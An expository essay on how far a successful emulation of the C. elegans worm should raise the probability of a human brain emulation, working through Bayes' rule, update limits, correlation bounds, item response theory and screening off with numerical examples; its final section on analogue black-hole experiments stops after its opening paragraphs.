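# Does success with a simpler system raise the probability of success with a harder one?

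## What would it mean for an emulated worm to be evidence about a human brain?

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a brain's components, and the causal processes inside it, closely enough to behave as that brain would and for the same reasons. Nobody has yet built one for any animal. The usual long-term goal is to emulate the human brain, which has tens of billions of neurons (the cells that carry the brain's signals), but much of the work concerns animals with far fewer. The smallest is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. People interested in human emulation therefore follow the work on the worm, and want to know how much a successful emulation of *C. elegans* should raise the estimated probability of a human one.

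In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), the blogger Jeff Kaufman wrote that progress towards emulating the human brain is hard to judge because the brain is so large, so he looked at the worm instead. Biologists had published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and computers had been able to handle that many for at least as long. He reasoned that after 25 years an emulated worm should exist. He found three attempts at a complete model, none of them finished, and raised his estimate of how hard human emulation would be. Ten years later another post on the same forum, *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), also treated the worm as an indicator for the whole field.

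Readers who answered Kaufman disagreed about what emulating a worm would imply. One suspected that most of the difficulty lies inside individual cells, which are about equally complicated in small and large brains. In that case, a worm emulation would arrive only when emulations of larger brains were close behind. If the main hurdle is complicated wiring, the same reader expected a long gap between worm and human. Success with a worm would therefore be much stronger evidence that human emulation was near if the difficulty lies mainly in the cells.

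The *simpler system* is the one in which people observe success or failure, here the worm. The *harder system* is the related one whose chance of success they want to estimate, here the human brain. "Simpler" is a rough word, since the animal with the fewest neurons may not be the easiest to emulate. In Kaufman's follow-up, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth argued that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain such as the retina might be far easier than the worm. He said physiological data on worm neurons were so sparse that for many synapses (the junctions between neurons) nobody knew whether the signal excited or inhibited the receiving cell. Stephen Larson, who coordinated an open-source worm model, disagreed, saying that the retina then had no complete wiring map and that controlling the inputs and outputs of a piece of mammalian tissue is orders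 of magnitude harder.

### Emulation and simulation

The fullest recent survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A *simulation* produces the same outputs as a system when given the same starting conditions and inputs, but its internal workings can differ. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

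Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different inner workings could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory's physical trace, or would report that there was none.

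In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a separate artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked realistically on six legs, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless" despite its correct behaviour.

The phrase "at some chosen level" leaves a good deal open. A modeller can treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, or divide it into many electrical compartments, or go down to individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models along seven scales:

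- how accurate the wiring is
- what share of the neurons the model includes
- how many cell types it distinguishes
- how finely it represents each neuron
- how finely it divides time
- whether it includes neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave
- whether it includes plasticity, the changes in neurons and synapses by which a brain learns and remembers

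They set a minimum on these scales, which they call a "minimal brain emulation", and reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and its faithfulness, meaning how well its predictions match the living animal, is measured separately. They consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

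Building an emulation takes three capabilities. First, researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living animal, optically or with electrodes, to learn how the cells behave and to have data for checking the finished model. Second, after the animal dies, they must map the wiring by slicing the preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, imaging the sections and tracing every neuron through them. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Third, they must turn both kinds of data into a running model, preferably attached to a simulated or robotic body so that they can compare its movements with the animal's.

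### The five animals

Zanichelli and colleagues organise their survey around five species, and the same five appear in most of the argument about small and large brains.

| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the worm | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 1 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 330 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Adult fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 | about 450 | 0.04 mm³ |
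| Mouse | about 70 million | about 230,000 | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 290 million | about 1.2 million mm³ |

The zebrafish count is for a larva a few days old; an adult has about 10 million neurons. The fly's count covers only the brain, and adding the nerve cord brings a male's central nervous system to about 166,000. The often-repeated human figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024) compared the studies behind it in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and concluded that the true number could be anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. Even 61 billion is nearly 900 times the mouse's count, so the comparison still holds.

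The gaps in neuron count between the animals are very uneven. A zebrafish larva and a fly have similar numbers of neurons, but a mouse has about 500 times as many as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

Work at the top of the table could help at the bottom in two ways. In the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fly, researchers can hope to collect recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual. They could then leave details out of a model one at a time to see which omissions make it less accurate. They could also learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry. That skill would be essential for large brains, because light scatters in deep tissue and no foreseeable method can record every neuron in a mouse at once. Zanichelli and colleagues say that this programme would "de-risk" the larger projects, and that a full model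 of the zebrafish, a vertebrate, could broadly validate the whole enterprise. They also warn that it is hard to extrapolate from the worm to other organisms. "De-risk", "validate" and "extrapolate" all loosely describe how a probability should change given new evidence.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The probability of a human emulation is a *degree of belief*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a person is, given what the person knows. It can't be measured as a frequency, because nobody can rerun history and count how often it ends in a human emulation. A *conditional probability*, written P(H | E) and read "the probability of H given E", is the degree of belief in H on the supposition that E is true. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in, the *posterior* is its probability afterwards, and the *update* is the change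 from one to the other.

Suppose you know from experience that there is a 20 per cent chance your neighbour is away. Then, in the evening, you notice the day's post still sticking out of the letterbox. This happens 90 per cent of the time when the neighbour is away, and 15 per cent of the time when the neighbour is at home, through lateness or forgetfulness. Out of 100 evenings, you would expect the neighbour to be away on 20, with the post sticking out on 18 of them, and at home on 80, with the post sticking out on 12. The neighbour is therefore away on 18 of the 30 evenings when the post sticks out, so seeing it should raise your probability from 20 per cent to 60 per cent, an update of 40 percentage points.

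Odds make the arithmetic shorter. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here that is 90 divided by 15, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is 60 per cent again. In symbols:

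P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form, and it follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that H and E are both true is P(H) × P(E | H), and dividing it by P(E) gives P(H | E). The same steps with not-H give P(not-H | E). Dividing the first result by the second cancels P(E).

Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis only through the likelihood ratio. If the letterbox had been so small that post always stuck out of it, the ratio would have been 1, and seeing the post would not have changed the odds.

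Let W stand for a successful worm emulation and H for a successful human one. A worm success multiplies the odds on H by P(W | H) / P(W | not-H). The numerator is the probability that a worm emulation came first, in futures where someone does emulate a human brain. The denominator is the probability of a worm emulation in futures where nobody ever does. The reader who blamed the cells expects the denominator to be small, and so the ratio to be high, because whatever keeps people from emulating a human brain would mostly keep them from emulating a worm too. Someone who blames the wiring expects worm emulations in both kinds of future, and gets a ratio not far above 1.

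P(W | H) and P(H | W) are easy to confuse, but they are different quantities, like the 90 per cent and the 60 per cent in the neighbour example. Someone can be almost certain that a world with emulated humans would have had emulated worms first, and still think that most worlds with emulated worms never produce emulated humans.

The rule also applies to Kaufman's inference from failure. If emulating a worm would raise the probability of emulating a human brain, then failing to emulate one, after a period in which it might have happened, must lower that probability. The size of the drop depends on how hard people were trying.

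### Possible, more probable, sooner

People who call a small brain a stepping stone to a large one may mean any of three things, and they often don't distinguish between them.

Calling an emulated worm evidence about a human brain may mean that it would show human emulation to be possible in principle. It would refute the view that no living nervous system can run as software, but not the narrower view that human brains are special. Many people in this debate accepted from the start that human emulation was possible in principle. Kaufman thought it very likely that everything that makes a person who they are is encoded in the brain's physical structure, but he still did not expect anyone to upload a human this century. A working worm would give someone in that position little new evidence on the question of principle.

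People who call an emulated worm evidence about a human brain may mean that it makes human emulation *more probable*. The likelihood ratio measures this claim, which can be true or false whatever one thinks about whether human emulation is possible, since many possible things will never be done.

Or they may mean that human emulation comes *sooner*. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report, described human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", treating only the date as uncertain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay to the report, also argues about timing, in terms of decades. Unlike the other two claims, a claim about timing has to consider what a success would cause. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an emulated mouse to be the milestone that triggers massive investment in human-scale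 work. That investment would speed up progress even if the mouse had taught neuroscientists nothing new about human brains.

Kaufman's 2011 forecast combines the two routes. He used the worm as a measure of difficulty, supposing that it would take 25 years of work in all and that a human would need about a hundred times as much discovery, or 2,500 years. He then divided by ten because he expected early successes, such as the worm, to make the project look practical and attract more people, which gave 250 years. He said that both factors were guesses.

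The claims about probability and timing overlap when a forecast has a deadline. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that a human emulation will happen eventually, and thinks half of that chance falls before 2100. Their probability of success by 2100 is then 40 per cent. If a worm success brings in funding, and three quarters of the chance now falls before 2100, that probability rises to 60 per cent, while the probability of eventual success stays at 80 per cent. A forecaster who reports only the probability by 2100 seems to have learned something about whether human brains can be emulated, even though only the expected timing has changed.

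This section mainly considers the claim that success with a simpler system makes human emulation more probable because of what that success reveals. The question is still hypothetical. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* finds the field not much closer to a whole simulated worm brain than it was in the 2010s. Discussing the fly brains that played video games on social media in September 2026, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

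## How large can the update be?

The more confident people already are that someone will emulate a worm, the less they can learn about human brains when it happens. Bayes' rule gives the exact limit. With W again standing for a successful worm emulation and H for a successful human one, the rule in terms of probabilities instead of odds is

P(H | W) = P(H) × P(W | H) / P(W)

A successful worm emulation (W) multiplies the probability of a human emulation (H) by P(W | H) / P(W). Since P(W | H) can't be more than 1, the multiplier can't be more than 1/P(W). If the worm emulation had a 90 per cent chance of success beforehand, its success can make a human emulation at most 1.11 times as probable. If it had a 20 per cent chance, the limit is five times.

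In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), James Joyce points out that this multiplier is the same in both directions: W raises the probability of H by the same factor by which H would raise the probability of W. Suppose you give worm emulation a 90 per cent chance of success. Learning that human emulation will succeed could raise that probability to at most 100 per cent, a factor of about 1.11. Success with the worm can therefore raise your probability of human emulation by at most the same factor.

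Joyce uses the same reasoning to explain why scientists value surprising evidence. Suppose heart attacks always cause both severe chest pain and shortness of breath. Severe chest pain is a much better sign of a heart attack than shortness of breath because it is much rarer.

The update reaches the limit when the two successes are *nested*, so that the harder one cannot happen without the simpler one, because P(W | H) is then exactly 1. The table is based on an illustrative prior of 10 per cent for the human emulation and the assumption that nobody can emulate a human without first emulating a worm.

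| P(W) beforehand | P(H) after a worm success | P(H) after a worm failure | Likelihood ratio of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0% | 1.125 |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 9 |

The worm emulation is the same in every row, and only the expectations differ. Depending on those expectations, the probability of emulating a human brain either barely moves or rises to 50 per cent.

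Real worm and human emulations may not be nested. If Hayworth is right that some mammalian tissue is easier to emulate than the worm, a project might skip the worm. Suppose that only 80 per cent of the futures with human emulations also have worm emulations, and that P(W) is 50 per cent. A worm success then raises P(H) from 10 to 16 per cent, rather than to the 20 per cent that nesting would give, and a failure lowers it to 4 per cent.

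The limit applies to the multiplier, so it matters most to people who start with a low probability. Someone who gives human emulation a one in a thousand chance, and worm emulation one in five, can't go above five in a thousand after worm emulation succeeds.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, provides a real estimate of P(W). On its question *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020), 115 forecasters gave a 33 per cent chance that a worm upload good enough to satisfy top computational neuroscientists would happen before 2030. A success by then could therefore triple P(H) at most. The actual multiplier would probably be much smaller, because P(H) would triple only if human emulation could never happen without a worm upload before 2030. The 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) gave a median date of November 2073,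 which leaves more than four decades after the deadline for a worm upload to come first. If 45 per cent of the futures with human emulations had a worm upload before 2030, success would multiply P(H) by less than 1.4.

### Correlated successes

People often say that two successes are correlated, without giving any conditional probabilities. The correlation r between two yes-or-no events is a number between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when neither event carries any information about the other. Write h for P(H) and w for P(W). If the events were independent, both would happen with probability h × w. A correlation of r adds r × √(h(1−h)) × √(w(1−w)) to this, where the two square roots are the standard deviations of the two events. Dividing the total by w gives the probability of the harder success after the simpler one:

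P(H | W) = h + r × √(h(1−h)(1−w)/w)

If h is 0.1, w is 0.5 and r is 0.2, the square root is 0.3 and the updated probability is 0.16. This is the case described above, in which a project might skip the worm.

Even someone who thinks that worms and humans are closely linked cannot use a correlation as high as 0.8 with these probabilities. The formula would give a human emulation a 34 per cent chance after a worm success, but the matching formula for a worm failure, h − r × √(h(1−h)w/(1−w)), would give minus 14 per cent, and a probability cannot be negative.

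A correlation of 1 would mean that the two events always happen together or fail together, and then they would have to be equally probable. If the worm has a 50 per cent chance and the human 10 per cent, then in at least 40 per cent of futures the worm succeeds and the human doesn't. Those futures keep the correlation down however close the connection is. Azzone, Bechi and Sbaiz (2026), in *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction*, derive the exact maximum:

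r_max = (min(h, w) − hw) / √(h(1−h)w(1−w))

When H has a 10 per cent chance and W has a 50 per cent chance, the maximum correlation is 0.05 divided by 0.15, or 0.33. Putting 0.33 into the formula for P(H | W) gives 20 per cent, the same as in the nested case. When h is smaller than w, the maximum correlation equals the square root of the ratio of the odds on H to the odds on W. With H still at 10 per cent, it is 0.11 if the worm had a 90 per cent chance and 0.67 if it had a 20 per cent chance.

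*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) gives another example, in which events with probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent can have any correlation between −0.327 and 0.763. Its method accepts any correlation from the user, but if that correlation is impossible, it returns the nearest joint probability that the two events can have. This is a sensible safeguard for anyone who guesses correlations. A correlation of 0.33 is the highest possible between success with a worm at 50 per cent and success with a human at 10 per cent, though it would be fairly weak between two events with equal probabilities.

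### Gains and losses must balance

The present probability of a human emulation is an average of the probability after a worm success and the probability after a worm failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(H) = P(W) × P(H | W) + P(not-W) × P(H | not-W)

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Before the result is known, the expected value of the posterior equals the prior. Anyone whose probability would rise after a success must therefore lower it after a failure.

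Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took either a wicked life or a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, because they believed witches take care to seem virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against her. If every possible observation would raise the accusers' confidence, they should have been more confident before they observed anything. If their initial confidence was right, at least one of these observations had to count in her favour.

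An enthusiast for human emulation could easily make the same mistake by planning to treat a working worm emulation as strong evidence, but to dismiss a failed one because worms are peculiar animals. If their peculiarities make a failure uninformative, they make a success uninformative too.

The possible rise and fall can differ in size. The fall divided by the rise is P(W) / P(not-W), so if success with the simpler system has a 90 per cent chance, failure would lower the probability of success with the harder one nine times as much as success would raise it. In the first row of the nested table, the human probability can rise by 1.1 percentage points or fall by 10. If the worm's chance of success is 20 per cent, the human probability can rise by 40 points or fall by 10.

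People can often predict which way their probabilities will move, since the more likely result usually brings the smaller change. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger therefore expects, with 80 per cent confidence, to see no sign and to move up to 10 per cent. This is rational because the risk drops to zero in the other 20 per cent of cases, which keeps the average at 8 per cent.

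Forecasts for questions with a deadline change in a similar way. A forecaster who sees a 33 per cent chance of a worm upload before 2030 should expect to lower that figure slightly in most months, as time runs out, and to raise it sharply in the rare month with a breakthrough.

Two papers use the principle to test whether people or machines update properly. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a language model's starting beliefs predict the changes in those beliefs. For a rational reasoner, the slope of that relationship should be zero. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses a related law that beliefs must, on average, move by as much as uncertainty falls. Someone whose opinions swing back and forth without getting closer to certainty is overreacting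 to the evidence.

### Successes that people have already priced in

News about a large project usually arrives in pieces, so forecasts may need updating before the project succeeds or fails. In the nested case where the worm starts at 50 per cent and the human at 10, a worm success would raise the human to 20 per cent. Suppose a promising interim result raises the worm's chance to 90 per cent, and affects the human forecast only by making the worm more likely. The human probability should immediately rise to 0.9 × 20 per cent plus 0.1 × 0 per cent, which is 18 per cent. This is Jeffrey conditioning, Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on evidence that falls short of certainty.

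When the finished worm emulation is announced, a specialist who followed the project will raise their probability of a human emulation only from 18 to 20 per cent. Someone who had heard nothing about the project, and still gave the worm a 50 per cent chance, should double their estimate that day, from 10 to 20 per cent. The specialist's small update doesn't show that the worm was poor evidence, because the specialist had already taken most of that evidence into account.

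A success that comes on schedule should change the probability of success with a harder system only a little. If a forecaster was 90 per cent confident of success with a worm by 2035, and it comes in 2034, most of its effect was already in the forecast. A success that comes ten years early had a much lower prior probability, so it can justify a larger update.

People often fail to account for what they already expect to happen when they set their current probabilities, and Carlsmith gives himself as an example. He had published a 5 per cent probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and a 65 per cent probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. The catastrophe can't happen without the AI, so his numbers implied that once such AI existed, he would on average put the probability of catastrophe at about 8 per cent (5 divided by 65). He realised that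 he would be much more worried than that, and decided that 5 per cent was too low.

The same check applies to brain emulation. Someone who gives human emulation a 2 per cent chance and worm emulation an 80 per cent chance should imagine reading that the worm emulation has succeeded. If they expect they would then give human emulation 20 per cent, their numbers are inconsistent, because the first two figures allow at most 2.5 per cent. They can raise the 2 per cent now, lower the 80 per cent, or decide that 20 per cent would be an overreaction, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which correction is right.

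Carlsmith also gives a version of the limit that covers all future evidence at once. Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will ever grow x-fold, so they should see at most a 50 per cent chance that it will double and a 10 per cent chance that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 1 per cent thought they had a 50 per cent chance of reaching 10 per cent, those futures alone would contribute 5 per cent to the average, so their present probability would have to be at least 5 per cent.

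The rule doesn't work in reverse. Someone at 10 per cent can reasonably expect a 60 per cent chance of falling to 5 per cent, as long as they also expect a 40 per cent chance of rising to 17.5 per cent.

### Choosing a simpler system that will teach something

A research funder may want to know, before any results come in, which of several simpler projects will be most informative about the harder one. A natural measure is the typical size of the update, calculated as the square root of the average squared change, with success and failure weighted by their probabilities. For the three rows of the nested table, this is about 3 percentage points with the worm at 90 per cent, 10 points at 50 per cent and 20 points at 20 per cent.

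By this measure, the worm project is a poor source of evidence because it is almost certain to succeed, although a failure would be very informative. It may still be worth funding for the tools and data it would produce. The measure is highest when the simpler project is just as unlikely to succeed as the harder one and the two always succeed or fail together. But then the simpler project is no easier than the harder one, so there is no advantage in doing it first.

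Forecasters have begun to measure how informative different early questions are about a later one. For a 2024 report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, how various nearer-term outcomes would change their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Questions due to resolve in 2030 that came from structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that many of the early milestones people watch provide little evidence about the outcome they care about.

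*CruxBench* (2026) applies the idea to language models, which have to propose early questions, or "cruxes", whose answers should move a long-range forecast. Measuring their success is difficult because observers see only the forecasts before and after the answer, not what the forecast would have been if the answer had gone the other way. Suppose a forecast for human emulation rises from 10 to 20 per cent after a worm success. The worm project may have had a 50 per cent chance of success, with failure taking the human forecast to zero. Or it may have had a 20 per cent chance, with failure taking the forecast only to 7.5 per cent. The observed rise is the same in both cases, but the forecast depended much more on the worm result in the first.

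### Difficulty and ability

All these calculations treat P(W) as given. In practice it depends on how hard the simpler task is and on how capable the people attempting it are, and their capability is one of the things a success reveals. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of this kind in 1960 for analysing tests and questionnaires. It belongs to a family of methods called item response theory. In the Rasch model each person has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and both are numbers on the same scale:

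P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by e, or about 2.718.

For emulation, "ability" means how good the whole field will turn out to be at building working brain models. Suppose ability is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and the target has a difficulty of 6. The chance of success at the target is 0.25 per cent if ability is 0 and 4.7 per cent if it is 3, which averages to 2.5 per cent. The next table shows the effect of attempting a simpler task first, for three levels of difficulty.

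| Difficulty of simpler task | Chance of success if ability is 0 | Chance of success if ability is 3 | Likelihood ratio of success, for ability 3 | Target after success | Target after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 1.05 | 2.55% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 18.2% | 81.8% | 4.5 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 4.5 | 1.1% | 18.2% | 16.6 | 4.5% | 2.3% |

A field of either ability would almost certainly manage the task at −3, so success there is almost no evidence of which ability the field has. Failure there would cut the target's chance of success to about a fifth of what it was. The task at 1.5 lies halfway between the two possible abilities and distinguishes well between them. Success there raises the probability that the ability is 3 from 50 to 82 per cent.

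Even so, the probability of success at the target rises to only 3.9 per cent. The success is good evidence that the field is capable, but a capable field would still probably fail at the target. A field with an ability of 3 has odds of about 4.5 to 1 of succeeding at difficulty 1.5. The target is 4.5 units harder, which divides those odds by about 90, to about 1 to 20. Even if we were certain that the ability was 3, the target's chance of success would be only 4.7 per cent.

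This success raises the target's probability by more than 50 per cent in relative terms, or by 1.4 percentage points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that philosophers disagree about whether ratios or differences measure evidence better. Someone deciding whether to plan for human emulation needs the final probability, which is still under 4 per cent.

The size of the update depends heavily on how far apart the two tasks are in difficulty. If the target had a difficulty of 3 instead of 6, the same success at 1.5 would raise the probability of success at the target from 27 to 42 per cent.

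The low ceiling also depends on the assumption that the field's ability can't be more than 3. If abilities of 0, 3 and 6 were equally likely, the probability of success at difficulty 6 would start at 18 per cent, and a success at difficulty 1.5 would raise it to 27 per cent. So two people who agree about how hard the worm and the human are can still update by different amounts if only one of them takes seriously the possibility that the field is far more capable than it has shown.

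Psychometricians can estimate the difficulty of exam questions because many people answer the same ones. Brain emulation has only a few tasks and one field attempting them, so forecasters must use their judgement to decide how difficult it is to emulate a worm or a human brain. The model also assumes that, once the field's ability is known, success at one task gives no further evidence about success at another. Ability, a single number, must therefore represent everything the two projects have in common, including any assumption about how brains work on which both depend.

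## What makes the two successes rise and fall together?

Different teams would probably build the worm and human emulations, many years apart, so if the two successes are correlated, something has to connect them. One possible connection is the ability of the field, as in the Rasch model. Another is a fact about brains that both projects rely on.

A *shared assumption* is a claim that success in both systems depends on. For the worm and the human, an important candidate is claim X, that wiring plus generic cell properties is enough to reproduce a brain's function. If X is true, a team with a complete connectome can fill in standard values for each type of neuron and synapse, and the model will work. Otherwise, the team also has to measure properties of individual cells and synapses that a connectome doesn't capture, and a human brain has vastly more cells and synapses than a worm's. The table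 gives some illustrative numbers.

| | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a worm emulation (W) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a human emulation (H) | 0.30 | 0.02 |

None of these numbers was measured, although 0.40 happens to match the median answer neuroscientists gave to a similar question in a survey. Human emulation has only a 30 per cent chance even if X is true, because someone would still have to scan the brain, pay for the work and run the result. It still has a 2 per cent chance if X is false, because people might find another way.

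Out of 1,000 possible futures, X is true in 400, and a worm emulation succeeds in 320 of those. X is false in the other 600, and a worm emulation succeeds in 120 of them. X is therefore true in 320 of the 440 futures with a worm emulation, which is 73 per cent. Before any news about the worm, the probability of a human emulation is

P(H) = 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132

After a worm success it is

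P(H | W) = 0.727 × 0.30 + 0.273 × 0.02 = 0.224

A worm failure would lower the chance of X to 14 per cent and the chance of a human emulation to 6 per cent. The correlation between the two successes, which follows from the numbers in the table, is 0.24 out of a possible maximum of 0.44.

### The update as a product

The calculation assumes that the worm success affects the human forecast only through X. If the lights go out in your house, you should expect your neighbour's to be out too, because there may be a power cut. Once the electricity company confirms the power cut, you learn nothing more about your neighbour's lights from your own. In the same way, X *screens off* the worm success if, once we know whether X is true, learning of that success doesn't change our forecast for the human brain. In symbols, P(H | X and W) = P(H | X), and P(H | not-X and W) = P(H | not-X).

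With screening off, the probabilities of H after and before the worm success are

P(H | W) = P(H | X) × P(X | W) + P(H | not-X) × [1 − P(X | W)]

P(H) = P(H | X) × P(X) + P(H | not-X) × [1 − P(X)]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(H | W) − P(H) = [P(H | X) − P(H | not-X)] × [P(X | W) − P(X)]

The first factor is the difference X makes to the probability of human emulation, and the second is the change in the probability of X after a worm success. Here they are 0.28 and 0.327, and their product, 0.092, is the rise in the probability of human emulation from 13.2 to 22.4 per cent. If either factor were close to zero, the update would be too.

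| Change to the example | First factor | Second factor | P(H) before | P(H) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.327 | 13.2% | 22.4% |
| The worm has a 70% chance even if X is false | 0.28 | 0.032 | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| X already has a probability of 95% | 0.28 | 0.037 | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| The human has only a 3% chance if X is true | 0.01 | 0.327 | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The second row could describe a team that measures all 302 worm neurons one by one. That approach might work whether or not generic cell properties are enough, so its success would be weak evidence about X. In the last row, the human project would probably fail for reasons unrelated to X, such as cost.

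A *specific obstacle* is a difficulty found in only one of the two systems. If it arises only in the human brain, it shrinks the first factor, as in the last row. If it arises only in the worm, it can make a worm failure less informative. Suppose worm neurons are so hard to record from that the chance of a worm emulation halves, to 0.40 if X is true and 0.10 if X is false. A success is still four times as likely if X is true, so it raises the human probability to 22.4 per cent, as before. But a failure now lowers it to 10.6 per cent rather than 6, because the recording problem might explain the failure.

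### Support does not always pass along a chain

A worm success can support X, and X can support human emulation, without the worm success supporting human emulation. Roche gives an example with a pack of cards in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*. Learning that a card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to zero.

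Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that support passes along the chain if the middle claim screens off the original evidence. This follows from the product identity, because the product of two positive factors is positive. In the card example, the middle claim doesn't screen off the evidence, because learning that the card is a heart rules out a diamond even if you already know that the card is red.

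Real projects are unlikely to have perfect screening off. A worm success might show that the field is more capable than people thought, or it might attract money. The exact change in P(H) is then the product plus two more terms:

P(X | W) × [P(H | X and W) − P(H | X)] + P(not-X | W) × [P(H | not-X and W) − P(H | not-X)]

Suppose a human emulation has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding when X is true and a worm emulation has succeeded, compared with 30 per cent when we know only that X is true. The first extra term is then 0.727 × 0.03, or 2.2 percentage points, and a worm success raises the probability of a successful human emulation to 24.5 per cent instead of 22.4.

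Roche proved that support still passes along the chain if neither of the square brackets in the extra terms is negative. The update is then at least as large as the product. One of Shogenji's examples satisfies this weaker condition but not his own. Suppose that living in India makes a person more likely to speak Hindi, and the Dalai Lama tells you, in Hindi, that he lives there. His statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi, partly because it indicates that he lives in India but mostly because he made it in Hindi. For emulation, a bracket could be negative if funders responded to a worm success by paying for more work on worms instead of developing human-scale scanning.

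Roche also discusses a zoo animal that looks like a zebra, an example adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The animal's appearance supports the claim that it is a zebra, and a zebra can't be a disguised mule. But its appearance may not support the claim that it isn't a disguised mule, since a disguised mule would look the same. A brain model can present the same problem. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being a faithful emulation, a 30 per cent chance of being an imitation trained only to reproduce an animal's movements, and a 50 per cent chance of being broken. Suppose also that faithful emulations move realistically 90 per cent of the time, imitations always do, and broken models do 10 per cent of the time. Realistic movement then raises the probability of a faithful emulation from 20 to 34 per cent, but it also raises the probability of an imitation from 30 to 57 per cent.

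Even when support passes along a chain, it weakens on the way. Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, proved that when the middle of a chain screens off the evidence from the far end, the evidence confirms the far end less than it confirms the middle. In the worm example, a success has a likelihood ratio of 4 for X but only 1.9 for human emulation. Uncertainty about whether the worm emulation succeeded adds another link. If people would announce a success 90 per cent of the time when it was real and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, an announcement would raise the probability of human emulation to 20.3 per cent.

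### Black holes in the laboratory

Philosophers of physics have studied this kind of inference closely in the case of black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off thermal radiation, but it would be far too faint for astronomers to detect against the background radiation of the universe. In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying fluids instead. If a fluid flows faster than sound travels through it, sound can't escape upstream, much as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for sound near such a "dumb hole" have the same form as those for light near a black hole. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the acoustic version of Hawking's radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum object.

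Physicists disagree about whether such experiments are evidence about real black holes. Steinhauer spoke of confirming Hawking's prediction, while Daniel Harlow said the experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes". In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) worked out what would have to be true for Steinhauer to be right.

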